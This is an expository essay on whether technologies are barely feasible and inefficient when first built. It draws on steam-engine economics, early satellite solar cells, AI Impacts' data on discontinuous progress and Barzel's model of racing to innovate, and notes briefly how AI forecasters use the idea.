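# Why technologies tend to be barely feasible and inefficient when first built

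## What the claim says and how the argument runs

ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, held 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. It could calculate, but the economist Nathan Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that a machine that needs 18,000 tubes to work at once is bound to be unreliable. Later computers did the same work at a tiny fraction of the size and cost.

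Economists, historians and AI forecasters have drawn a general claim from the early versions of many technologies. People tend to build a thing as soon as they can get it to work at all, so the first version barely does its job and wastes a great deal. Some forecasters add that if first versions fall short by a fairly regular amount, one can guess in advance how the first machine to match a living organism will compare with it, and how much computation the first AI system to match a person will need relative to a human brain.

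### Terms

The first version of a technology is the earliest device that does a given task, even if it is impractical. The task has to be stated because one technology can serve many tasks. The first aeroplane to leave the ground under power and the first to cross an ocean are both first versions, though they came some sixteen years apart.

Efficiency means useful output per unit of a named resource, such as work per joule of fuel or tasks per dollar. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, report that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took 7 pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, so output per pound of coal rose about eightfold. Naming the resource matters because a device can use one resource efficiently and another inefficiently. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time a Boeing 747 took, but its fuel cost per passenger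 mile was at least 15 times as great.

The feasibility threshold is the level of performance below which a device does not do its task or is not worth building. Minimum viable efficiency is the lowest efficiency at which a device is still worth building for a given use. It varies by use, so an air force will buy an engine that is too inefficient for any airline. Most devices must meet several requirements at once. The binding requirement is the hardest one to meet, so it determines when a device first works.

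Weight has often been the binding requirement for aircraft engines. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing piston engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year, according to Rosenberg, the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Overshoot is how far the first version exceeds the feasibility threshold. If the piston engine marks that threshold, this early turbine overshot it by a factor of about 2.5.

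Parity is the moment when a machine first equals an organism on a stated measure of performance, such as speed, range or a test score. The gap to biology is the ratio between a machine's efficiency and that of its living counterpart. A gap of ten means the machine uses ten times as much of the stated resource for the same output. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on a computer, which engineers use to count computation. An experience curve is the regular fall in a product's unit cost as cumulative production grows. Kline and Rosenberg put that fall at a factor of two or three for cars, industrial chemicals and airline seat-miles, and at more than five for light bulbs and semiconductor components.

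### Three claims that often travel together

The bare-feasibility claim is that the first version of a technology only just does its task. The waste claim is that the first version uses far more resources than later versions do. The clustering claim is that when machines match biology's performance at a task, the gap in efficiency between them is similar whatever the task. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these claims, but each can be true while the other two are false.

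Bare feasibility and inefficiency are separate properties, and a first machine could have either one without the other. For example, a machine might be built to fly a letter across a strait ten kilometres wide. If the first version can fly only 10.2 kilometres but burns no more fuel per kilometre than any version built in the next fifty years, it is barely feasible but not inefficient. If it can fly 300 kilometres without trouble but burns a hundred times as much fuel per kilometre as its successors, it is inefficient but more than barely feasible.

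Clustering concerns many tasks, so the example of the strait alone cannot settle it. It is also independent of the other two claims. The first machines to match animals at flying, swimming and digging could all barely work and waste fuel by later standards, yet there would be no cluster if the flyer used three times the energy of a bird, the swimmer 400 times that of a fish and the digger a tenth of what a mole needs. If all three machines needed ten times the energy of their animals, they would form a perfect cluster, even if they worked with ease and never improved afterwards.

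The gas turbine is a real example of a technology that fits one part of the claim but not the other. Its weight per horsepower was well within what was needed, which counts against the idea that first versions are barely feasible. But early jet engines burned much more fuel than later ones, which fits the idea that first versions are inefficient. The gas turbine is an awkward counterexample to bare feasibility, though, because Frank Whittle had already run one for aircraft on a test bench in 1937, so the British engine of 1941 is a first version only under some definitions of "first".

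### What counts as first built

Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have distinguished invention, the first demonstration that a thing can work, from innovation, its first commercial use, and diffusion, its spread. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago was an invention in this sense, because it demonstrated a controlled fission reaction but generated no electricity for sale. *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, observes that the world ignores the vast majority of inventions.

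If "first built" means a laboratory demonstration, the claim that first versions are crude is strongest but least informative. The experimenters only need the device to work once, and they can accept almost any running cost within their budget. The minimum viable efficiency is therefore very low, and it depends more on the sponsor's patience than on any property of the technology.

First paying use is a stricter standard than first demonstration, because a buyer compares the device with the alternatives on sale. The device therefore has to meet a real minimum, which changes when the alternatives change. Kline and Rosenberg note that chemists had largely completed the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but cheap natural rubber kept it off the market until the Second World War cut the natural supply. Builders may also have spent years improving a device before it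 finds a customer. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, cites a count of 27 major electrical and mechanical innovations of the twentieth century, most of which took more than ten years to go from invention to innovation. The claim that early versions are wasteful should therefore be weaker for first products than for first demonstrations.

A machine can reach parity with an organism before or after either of those dates. ENIAC was faster than human clerks at arithmetic from the start, whereas aeroplanes flew for decades before one could match the longest non-stop journeys of migrating birds. The first aeroplane to do so is the first version for that task, but it also inherits the improvements made to many earlier aeroplanes. The rule that first versions are crude therefore applies best to machines at parity when parity is what makes them worth building, and poorly when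 people had good reasons to build and refine weaker machines first.

Some technologies may also have no definite first version. Kline and Rosenberg call it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as one well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date, since most important innovations change drastically over their lifetimes. The first steam engine, for example, could be the steam-driven toys of antiquity, Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 or Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and how bad the first version was depends on which of these is chosen.

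### Where the idea comes from

Rosenberg gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1972 paper on the diffusion of technology, which he reprinted in a 1976 book of essays. In a passage that Schot and Geels quote in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, he called the typical invention "relatively crude and inefficient" when people first recognise it as something new, and thought it was bound to suit many of its later uses poorly. Schot and Geels pair this with the economic historian Joel Mokyr's description of new technologies as "hopeful monstrosities". They are hopeful because their backers believe in them and monstrous because they perform crudely.

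Rosenberg studied why inventions spread slowly, and part of his explanation was that new devices are often crude, so sensible customers wait. His later essay on uncertainty applies the same idea to forecasts that now look foolish. In 1949 Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw little market for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he was not far wrong about the computers of the time. Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become.

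Some of the support for this view is quantitative. Kline and Rosenberg cite a study by John Enos of four new petroleum refining processes. Enos measured the savings from introducing each process separately from the savings from later improvements to it. Introduction cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and later improvements cut them by considerably more. This is good evidence for the waste claim in one industry. Most of the other support consists of striking cases, and Rosenberg himself calls his discussion "anecdotal". He chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, which by definition improved enough to matter. An invention that stayed crude, or one that was nearly perfect from the beginning, would be less likely to appear in such a list.

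The other early source is Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981). Sahal is known for the idea of a technological guidepost, which TheoryHub's *technological guidepost* entry defines as a basic design that charts the course of later innovation. On this view, the first successful design matters mainly for the later improvements it makes possible. This fits well with the claim that first versions are poor, but doesn't imply it.

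Rick Korzekwa makes the broadest of the three statements in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches questions about the future of AI. He writes that the first version of a new technology is "almost always of very low practical value", and his cases run from the first Atlantic steamship to the first laser. He restricts the claim to advances that bring important new capabilities or mark a turning point in how people solve a problem. This excludes, for instance, record-breaking buildings that went up mainly because somebody wanted to build them and had the money. He credits Sahal's book in particular as a place where he had seen related ideas.

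He also proposed three other patterns: that progress speeds up after a major advance, that lesser-known advances usually come before it, and that experts disagree about what will work until it happens. He aimed to present all four claims rather than justify them, and although he had looked for counterexamples, he had made no serious attempt at a statistical analysis. His sample came mostly from a crowd-sourced search for sudden jumps in technological progress, which favoured advances with a clear measure of performance. Such a sample would seldom include a technology that grew out of many small changes. He also named an exception, the first nuclear weapon, whose makers had to solve many practical problems before they tested anything.

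Korzekwa estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally doubtful, each would have about a 16% chance of being mostly wrong. The chance is probably somewhat lower for the first-version pattern, because he describes two of the others as less robust. He expected new evidence to lead him to narrow the range of technologies the patterns cover, so it seems reasonable to treat the claim as a tendency with uncertain scope.

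Rosenberg's passage and Korzekwa's pattern support only the claim that technologies tend to be barely feasible and inefficient when first built. Neither compares machines with organisms, and clustering needs a separate argument.

### Four premises and a conclusion

1. There is a minimum level at which a device is worth building. Below it, the device fails at the task or costs more than anyone will pay.
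2. Builders act close to that minimum. Someone tries soon after success becomes possible, so the first version has little overshoot.
3. A first working design is far from the best one. Its builders have met the binding requirement and left much else rough.
4. The organism is a mature design for the same measure. Natural selection has worked on it for so long that its efficiency can stand for what a good design achieves.
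5. Therefore first machines at parity fall within a narrow band relative to organisms.

Premises 1 and 2 together make up the bare-feasibility claim, premise 3 states the waste claim and gives a reason for it, and the clustering claim is the conclusion. Premise 1 sets the band's upper limit, since nobody keeps building a machine so wasteful that it falls below the minimum viable efficiency. Premises 2 and 3 set the lower limit, because a first machine is unlikely to be much better than it has to be. Premise 4 treats the organism as a constant point of comparison, so that a ratio measured for birds means roughly the same thing as one measured for brains.

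What the premises do not supply is the word "narrow". Write *G* for the gap to biology, and let *E* stand for efficiency on one stated resource. Then

*G* = *E*(organism) / *E*(first machine) = [*E*(organism) / *E*(best design)] × [*E*(best design) / *E*(first machine)].

Premise 4 makes the first bracket roughly constant from task to task. Premise 3 makes the second bracket large, but it may still vary a great deal. Suppose that organisms are within a factor of two of the best design, in either direction, and that first machines are between 10 and 1,000 times worse than the best design. The gap then runs from 5 to 2,000, a spread of about two and a half orders of magnitude. The band is narrow only if first machines fall short of the best design by a similar factor in different fields.

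Premises 1 and 2 do not fill this gap, because the minimum efficiency depends on what users will pay. If the organisms are equally efficient at two tasks, but buyers will accept a running cost a hundred times higher for one of them, the first machine for that task can be a hundred times less efficient and still be worth building. So the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the ratio of the minimum efficiency to the organism's efficiency is similar across tasks, which only evidence about actual machines can support.

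AI forecasters took up the argument because it gives them a default expectation for a technology that nobody has built yet, which is how Korzekwa meant his patterns to be used. If the clustering claim holds, forecasters could be more exact. They could combine an estimate of the brain's computation with the typical gap between new technologies and their biological counterparts to estimate, in FLOP, the computation of the first human-level AI without knowing how it will work.

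## What sets the lowest efficiency worth building

The argument starts from the premise that a device is not worth building if its efficiency is below some minimum. For an engine that burns fuel, three prices are enough to calculate that minimum.

### The break-even condition

Let *E* be the engine's efficiency, the work it does per unit of fuel energy. Let *p* be the price of a unit of fuel energy, *v* the value of a unit of work to the engine's owner, and *k* all other costs per unit of work, namely the purchase price spread over the engine's life, repairs, and operators' wages.

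The engine burns 1/*E* units of fuel energy for each unit of work, so the fuel for that work costs *p*/*E*. The owner gains from running it if

*v* > *k* + *p*/*E*,

which, as long as *v* is greater than *k*, is the same as

*E* > *p* / (*v* − *k*).

The right-hand side is the minimum viable efficiency. As an invented example, if fuel energy costs 1 penny a unit, the work is worth 30 pence a unit, and capital and labour cost 10 pence per unit of work, the minimum is 1/20, or 5 percent. If fuel costs a tenth of a penny instead, the minimum drops to 0.5 percent. If fuel stays at a penny but the work is worth 110 pence, it drops to 1 percent. If the work is worth only 11 pence, the minimum is 100 percent, which no engine can reach. If the work is worth less than 10 pence, the engine loses money even on free fuel.

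A wasteful engine can be profitable if fuel is cheap or the work it does is valuable, and both conditions are external to the engine.

The value *v* also depends on the alternatives, because nobody pays more for work than the cheapest other method costs. Kitsikopoulos (2023), an economic historian, finds that the early steam engine was cheaper than horses but could not match the very low running costs of water and wind. An engine therefore had to be more efficient to be worth building beside a good stream than on dry ground. But Bottomley (2024) argues in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, from a count of engines in Suffolk, that some industrial processes could get the power they needed only from steam. In such cases *v* rises to whatever the finished job is worth.

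### Newcomen's engine at a coal pit and in Cornwall

Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A beam carried the motion to the pump rod. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat, so the engine burned a great deal of coal.

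Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton calculated the duty of fifteen engines at Newcastle. The nineteenth-century *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* gives their average as 5.59 million. With coal of average quality, each million of duty corresponds to a thermal efficiency of roughly 0.15 percent, so the Newcastle engines turned about 0.8 percent of the coal's energy into useful work. They burned some 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

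Bottomley explains that an engine this inefficient could pay either at a coal mine, where fuel was essentially free, or at a tin or copper mine in Cornwall, where the work was valuable enough to cover the running costs. Coal had to reach Cornwall by sea, so *p* was high there, and only a high *v* could make up for it. At a coal mine *p* was close to zero, and so was the minimum efficiency. Almost any engine that could lift the water was worth building there if it cost less to build and tend than a team of horses cost to keep.

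The measured duties only put a ceiling on each minimum, since owners presumably would not have kept running engines that lost money. The minimum must have been below about 0.8 percent at Newcastle and below about 1 percent in Cornwall, where Smeaton surveyed the engines in 1779 and found an average duty of 7.1 million. Duty was measured per bushel, and a bushel of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall weighed 94 pounds, against 84 for Newcastle coal. Per pound of coal, the Cornish engines were only about 13 percent better than the Newcastle ones.

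James Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. His engines in Cornwall averaged a duty of 17 to 20 million. The treatise cites an account of seventeen of them in 1793 that gave 19.57 million, though no authenticated report supports that figure. The two older engines at Poldice, which Boulton and Watt used as the baseline for their own, managed about seven million, so a Watt engine needed little more than a third of the coal for the same work.

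Watt's engine also cost more to build, so whether it was the better buy depended on the price of coal. *The Annual Cost of Watt vs. Newcomen Engines* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) describes a threshold price above which buyers preferred Watt's engine to the older Newcomen engine. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann had earlier put that threshold at 5 shillings and 10 pence a ton for a new pumping engine, and at 11 shillings and 3 pence for replacing a Newcomen engine that already worked. The second figure is higher because keeping an engine the owner had already paid for required no new capital.

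The break-even formula shows what this did to the older engine's minimum. Once Watt's engine was on sale, work from a Newcomen engine could be worth no more than the same work from one of Watt's. Write *E*(W) for the efficiency of Watt's engine and *K* for its extra capital and labour cost per unit of work. The lowest efficiency at which a new Newcomen engine was still worth buying then becomes

*p* / (*K* + *p*/*E*(W)).

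The lowest efficiency worth building is close to zero when coal is nearly free and approaches that of Watt's engine when coal is very expensive. If a Newcomen engine has a duty of about 7 million and Watt's about 20 million, the two break even at the threshold price. At half that price, a new Newcomen engine would have needed a duty of only about 4.2 million to be worth choosing, and at twice the price, about 10.4 million. In the same year, therefore, an engine with a duty of 7 million was worth buying in one county but not in another where coal was more expensive.

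The pattern of sales fits this fairly well. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, used a list of known engines that includes 616 of Newcomen's type and 479 of Watt's from 1775 to 1800. Across 41 counties with known coal prices, each extra shilling on the price of coal was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines per county, but had no statistically significant relation to the number of Watt engines. When they sorted 84 counties into cheap-coal and expensive-coal groups, expensive coal was associated with 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines per county. So expensive coal discouraged steam power in general, and especially the less efficient Newcomen engine.

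These are correlations between counties, and the counties with cheap coal were also the ones with coal mines to drain. The analysis controls for coal output, but that may not remove the effect entirely. The contrast is still clear in individual counties. Over the century, Northumberland, a coal county, acquired 163 Newcomen engines and 20 of Watt's, while Cornwall acquired 75 Newcomen engines and 56 of Watt's.

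Some collieries kept buying Newcomen engines long after Watt introduced his more efficient design. Caprington Colliery in Ayrshire ordered one in 1811, and National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's industrial revolution* suggests that abundant coal may have made efficiency less of a concern. According to ICE's *Smeaton vs Watt race to improve the steam engine*, Boulton and Watt charged customers a proportion of their fuel savings. Those savings were worth very little at a coal pit, so this pricing would have done little to persuade such a buyer to switch.

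A cheaper engine could also be worth building even if it burned more fuel. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick built high-pressure engines that released their used steam into the air. Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* reports that they tended to burn about 25 percent more coal than Watt's engines, but were compact and cheaper to install. In the formula, a lower *k* makes up for a lower *E*.

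### Solar cells on satellites

Bell Laboratories presented its silicon solar cell to the press in April 1954. Sunlight is free, so *p* is zero and nearly all the cost of the power is the cost of the cells. A buyer on a budget therefore cares about watts per dollar, which was very low at first. A one-watt cell cost $286 in 1956, according to Perlin's *Saved By the Space Race*. Daryl Chapin of Bell calculated that a homeowner would need $1.43 million worth of cells to power an average house. At $286 a watt, that would buy 5,000 watts.

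No homeowner with a connection to the grid would pay that. On Earth the cells sold only in novelties such as toys and transistor radios, probably because these need very little power. If a toy needs a hundredth of a watt, its cells cost less than $3.

A satellite cannot draw power from a grid. The US Army Signal Corps, which assessed solar cells for the American space programme, compared them with batteries that would run down in two to three weeks. A civilian panel overseeing the programme judged that nearly all the planned experiments would be far more valuable if they could run for several months. Vanguard 1, launched in March 1958, carried both power sources. Its batteries ran down after 19 days, while the solar-powered transmitter worked until 1964, according to Physics Today's *Launch of Vanguard 1*.

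IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites* puts the batteries' life at three months, but by either account they fell far short of what the scientists wanted. The article explains the choice of solar cells, at about $300 per watt, by saying that "cost was no object". By 2017 a watt cost about 40 cents, so the first serious customers paid about 750 times as much.

Sources also disagree about how much power the cells supplied. IEEE Spectrum says one watt in total, while *Spacecraft Technology* says about 10 milliwatts. At $300 per watt, the bare cells would have cost $300 or $3. Either sum is trivial next to the cost of a rocket, so the disagreement doesn't affect the economics.

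Even this buyer had a minimum, set by the satellite's physical limits rather than by watts per dollar. A small satellite has limited surface area and can carry little weight, so the cells had to produce enough power from the sunlight that fell on that surface. Perlin points out that transistors made this much easier because they drew so little power. The cells also had to survive launch, and the Signal Corps tested them on the noses of two high-altitude rockets before anyone relied on them in orbit.

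### Binding and free requirements

Vanguard's designers could waste money but not weight. A binding requirement is not always an efficiency. When it is something else, efficiency is a free requirement, meaning that the device can do its task at almost any efficiency.

Thomas Savery's early steam pump could raise water by suction only about 20 feet, as Nuvolari and colleagues note, so it was of little use in a deep mine, however cheap the coal. Newcomen's engine used a piston and beam to pump from greater depths, though it still burned a lot of fuel. At a coal pit, a pump had to reach deep water to be worth building, but it didn't have to be fuel-efficient.

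In a cotton mill, the binding requirement was instead steady motion. Newcomen's engine moved too unevenly to turn machinery directly, so some owners used it to pump water over a waterwheel, which then drove the machines. The wheel's energy losses added to the engine's. Later, engine users in Lancashire mostly stayed with Watt's low-pressure engine, even though a high-pressure engine from Cornwall was widely known to use much less fuel (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009, *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*).

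A flying machine is the opposite case, because an efficiency decides whether it works at all. The resource is weight, and the efficiency is the engine's power per kilogram. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes 30 watts to keep each kilogram in the air, and that the aircraft and pilot weigh 240 kilograms without the engine. An engine that produces 30 watts per kilogram can hold up only itself, and a bigger one does not help, because the extra power goes into lifting the extra engine. At 60 watts per kilogram, a 240-kilogram engine can lift the aircraft, and at 130 watts per kilogram, a 72-kilogram engine can. Spending more money or time does not change the 30-watt limit. A first aeroplane whose builders have only just solved this problem will therefore have an engine whose power per kilogram is close to the minimum.

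How efficiently an aircraft must use fuel depends on how long it has to fly. With the 240-kilogram engine, a one-minute flight takes about 0.2 kilograms of petrol if the engine turns 10 percent of the fuel's energy into work. At 1 percent it takes about 2 kilograms, which hardly matters. A ten-hour flight takes about 120 kilograms at 10 percent and nearly 1,200 kilograms at 1 percent, before counting the power needed to lift the fuel. Since 1,200 kilograms is more than twice the weight of the whole aircraft, fuel efficiency has a hard minimum too on long flights.

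Premise 1 therefore supports a forecast near the minimum efficiency only when the binding requirement is the efficiency being forecast. In that case, if builders start as soon as they can meet the requirement, the first version's efficiency will be close to the minimum. If the binding requirement is instead depth, smoothness or survival in orbit, the first version's efficiency could be just above the minimum or far above it, depending on which design happened to solve the hard problem.

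### Why a common minimum does not follow

Suppose every first machine did land exactly on its minimum. The gap to biology would then be

*G* = *E*(organism) × (*v* − *k*) / *p*.

So even with no overshoot, the gap depends on prices. Suppose an organism does the same task as the invented engine from earlier, with an efficiency of 20 percent. When fuel costs a penny a unit, the engine's minimum efficiency is 5 percent and the gap is a factor of 4. When fuel costs a tenth of a penny, the minimum is 0.5 percent and the gap is a factor of 40.

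The minimum depends on the organism only when the organism is the machine's main competitor. If a mine owner's alternative is a horse, the engine's work is worth what the horse's work costs, including feed. If the horse and the engine cost the same apart from feed and fuel, the engine breaks even when its efficiency is lower than the horse's by the ratio of the two energy prices. For example, if energy from oats costs ten times as much as energy from coal, the engine breaks even at a tenth of the horse's efficiency. Efficiency gaps between machines and organisms would cluster across tasks if this price ratio were similar everywhere and the other costs roughly cancelled out. That is possible, but it is an assumption about markets rather than about technology or evolution.

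The best defence of the argument is that the uses with very low minimum efficiencies come first. A new device starts out poor and improves, so the first customers it can satisfy are those with the least demanding requirements. Newcomen's engine was established in the Midlands coalfields long before it drove cotton machinery, and solar cells powered toys and satellites long before they powered houses. If a technology has many possible uses, at least one of them probably has a very low minimum. The early record will then be full of inefficient machines, even though most uses needed better ones.

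This explains well why first versions are often wasteful, although users don't always adopt a technology in the order it predicts. Nuvolari and colleagues think it highly likely that the first Newcomen engine was built in 1710 at Wheal Vor, a tin mine in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. Other Cornish mines adopted the engine only from the 1720s. The early start at Wheal Vor is consistent with the formula, since tin was valuable and a high *v* can offset a high *p*. But an observer could not have predicted the first engine's location by looking only for cheap fuel.

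The reply also supports clustering less than it supports waste. The lowest efficiency any customer will accept depends on who happens to need the device, such as a flooded colliery with coal to burn or a government with a satellite to launch. These customers have little in common, so there is no obvious reason for their minimum efficiencies to have a similar ratio to an organism's. Comparisons at parity also fix the task in advance, so a machine that has to match a horse at hauling cannot reach parity by pumping out a coal pit.

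## Why builders act close to the point where a thing first works

Knowing the minimum efficiency helps predict the first version only if builders start soon after they can reach that minimum. Premise 2 is that they do. One reason to believe it is that performance usually rises in small steps, so a device seldom far exceeds the level it needs when it first works. Builders who wait for a better design may also lose to a rival. But waiting can be the better choice when the future is uncertain, and some inventions appeared generations after people could apparently have made them.

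### Small steps

Suppose engineers improve a device one step at a time, and it becomes useful once its performance passes a threshold. The first version that passes the threshold can't exceed it by more than the size of the last step. If every step adds 5 points, the overshoot is between 0 and 5 points, and it averages 2.5 if the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps.

When the steps differ in size, the average overshoot depends on how much they vary. Renewal theory, a branch of probability about events that recur at irregular intervals, gives the answer for a threshold many steps away. If *X* is the size of a step and E[ ] means the average,

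mean overshoot ≈ E[*X*²] / (2E[*X*]).

For steps of exactly 5 points, this is 25/10, or 2.5 as before. The formula comes from laying the steps end to end along a line and putting the threshold at a random point on it. A step that is twice as long is twice as likely to contain that point. If *p*(*x*) is the share of steps of size *x*, the chance that a step of that size crosses the threshold is *x p*(*x*) / E[*X*]. On average the threshold falls halfway along the step, which leaves an overshoot of *x*/2. Multiplying the two and adding up over all sizes gives the formula. Similarly, people who turn up at a bus stop at random wait, on average, longer than half the average gap between buses, because they are more likely to arrive during a long gap.

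Rare leaps therefore have a disproportionate effect on the mean overshoot. Suppose 98 percent of steps add 2 points and 2 percent add 100. The average step is 3.96 points and the average squared step is 203.92, so the mean overshoot is about 26 points, compared with about 2 if every step were 3.96 points. Leaps supply slightly more than half of all progress, so the step that crosses the threshold is a leap about half the time. The mean is also a poor guide to any single case, because about half of first versions would exceed the threshold by less than 2 points and the rest by amounts spread evenly up to 100.

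Forecasters who compare machines with organisms care about ratios rather than points. If each improvement multiplies efficiency by some factor, the same formula applies to the logarithm of efficiency. Steps of 20 percent then give a typical overshoot of about 10 percent. If every step were a factor of ten, the typical overshoot would be the square root of ten, or about 3.2, and no first version would exceed the threshold by more than a factor of ten. So a first version can be orders of magnitude above the threshold only if the steps are very large.

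The formula assumes that the size of a step does not depend on where the threshold is. Builders who know where the threshold is may aim for it, and Korzekwa gives a reason to think this makes overshoot smaller. Each change to a design improves it in a few respects, often while making others worse, so the easiest way to reach a goal is to work on what the goal requires and neglect the rest. For example, a team that wants to fly a First World War bomber across the Atlantic needs to increase its range, and can do so partly by giving up its ability to carry bombs. A team that also wanted to carry bombs would have a harder problem and would probably finish later.

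### How often technologies leap

The main evidence on leaps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020. To find technologies that might have progressed abruptly, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). They collected about ninety suggestions, looked for historical data, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the ratings of chess programs.

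The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

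*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years across 38 trends. Eighteen of the trends had none, including the energy of particle accelerators and chess ratings. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. The paper traces those 14 to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor.

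On average across the trends, large and robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points but 14 percent of total progress. This is the same effect as in the example with steps of 2 and 100. If a feasibility threshold fell at a random point on one of these trends, the technology would cross it in one of these jumps about one time in seven.

A jump in the record doesn't by itself show overshoot, though. Overshoot is how far a device exceeds the level at which it first becomes useful, whereas AI Impacts compared each new device with the old trend. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but until 1919 none could fly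 the 1,600 or so miles across the ocean, so sixteen years of gains in speed entered the Atlantic record at once. Lack of range had kept aeroplanes from crossing, and the jump in speed doesn't show that the first one to cross had range to spare.

The ballistic missile is an even clearer case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can only go far if it starts fast. Grace estimates that a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to make the shortest Atlantic crossing, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 reached about 10,000 knots, which was some 35 times the speed of the previous record-holder in AI Impacts' data, a Lockheed Constellation, but only about 1.4 times Grace's estimate. Someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted both the jump and the small overshoot.

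The *Great Eastern* fits premise 2 badly. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about 1 mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but nobody had found it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

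The AI Impacts study probably exaggerates how often technologies jump, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts says its figures are at best a loose upper bound. About fifty of the suggested cases were still unexamined or unfinished. The choice of measure also affected the results. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and contained 32 of the 39 large jumps. Six trends came closer to tracking how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and contained no large jumps.

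The size of some jumps also depends on which curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates as the trend for naval ships had. Measurements fail to confirm other apparent jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey of 50 technologies, eight of which AI Impacts had also studied. The survey listed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, but a commenter from AI Impacts replied that the group's data had confirmed only three. On this evidence, most technologies cross their thresholds in small steps. Perhaps one in seven crosses in a big jump, and the true share is probably lower.

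### Racing to be first

Small steps keep overshoot low only if builders release the first version that works. They could instead keep improving it until it was far better than necessary before releasing it. In his 1968 paper *Optimal Timing of Innovations*, the economist Yoram Barzel showed why competition might prevent this, and might even lead them to build too early.

Suppose an innovation costs *I* to develop and then yields a yearly benefit *B* forever. *B* grows at a rate *g* whether or not anyone has built the innovation, for instance because its market is growing. The interest rate *r* is larger than *g*. A stream of benefits that starts at *B* and grows at rate *g* is worth *B*/(*r* − *g*) on the day it starts.

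Now suppose that several firms could develop the innovation, and that the first to do so keeps all the benefits. If one firm plans to wait until it can make a profit, another can take the whole prize by moving slightly sooner. This continues until no profit is left, which happens when *B*/(*r* − *g*) = *I*, or

*B* = (*r* − *g*)*I*.

A firm with no rivals can choose the date that is best overall. If it waits another year, it loses that year's benefit, *B*, but saves a year's interest on the development cost, *rI*. It should therefore wait until the benefit has caught up with the interest:

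*B* = *rI*.

If an innovation costs 100 to build, its annual benefit grows 6 percent a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, racing firms build when the benefit reaches 4 a year. The best time to build is about 15 years later, when the benefit reaches 10. Until then, the winner of the race earns less than the interest on what it spent, and only later growth makes up the loss. If the firms had waited, the innovation would have been worth 250 when built, a gain of 150 over its cost. That gain would have been worth about 33 at the time of the race, and competition eliminates all of it.

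How early the firms build depends on how fast the benefit grows. At 2 percent growth, they build when the benefit reaches 8 a year, which is about 11 years too soon. Without growth, they build at the right time.

Barzel's racing firms leave no margin above break-even, as premise 2 requires. But this margin is financial and may have little to do with efficiency. If the benefit grows only because more people want the product, a firm that waits 15 years could build the same device. Racing makes the first version less efficient only if engineers would have improved the design during the wait.

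The result also depends heavily on the winner keeping the benefits. If imitators copy the innovation at once and leave the winner with only 40 percent of the benefit, the firms wait until the total benefit reaches 10 a year, which happens to occur on the best date. If the winner can keep only 10 percent, the benefit has to reach 40, and the innovation arrives about 23 years late. Firms therefore race to be first only when the winner has a patent, a secret or some other lasting advantage.

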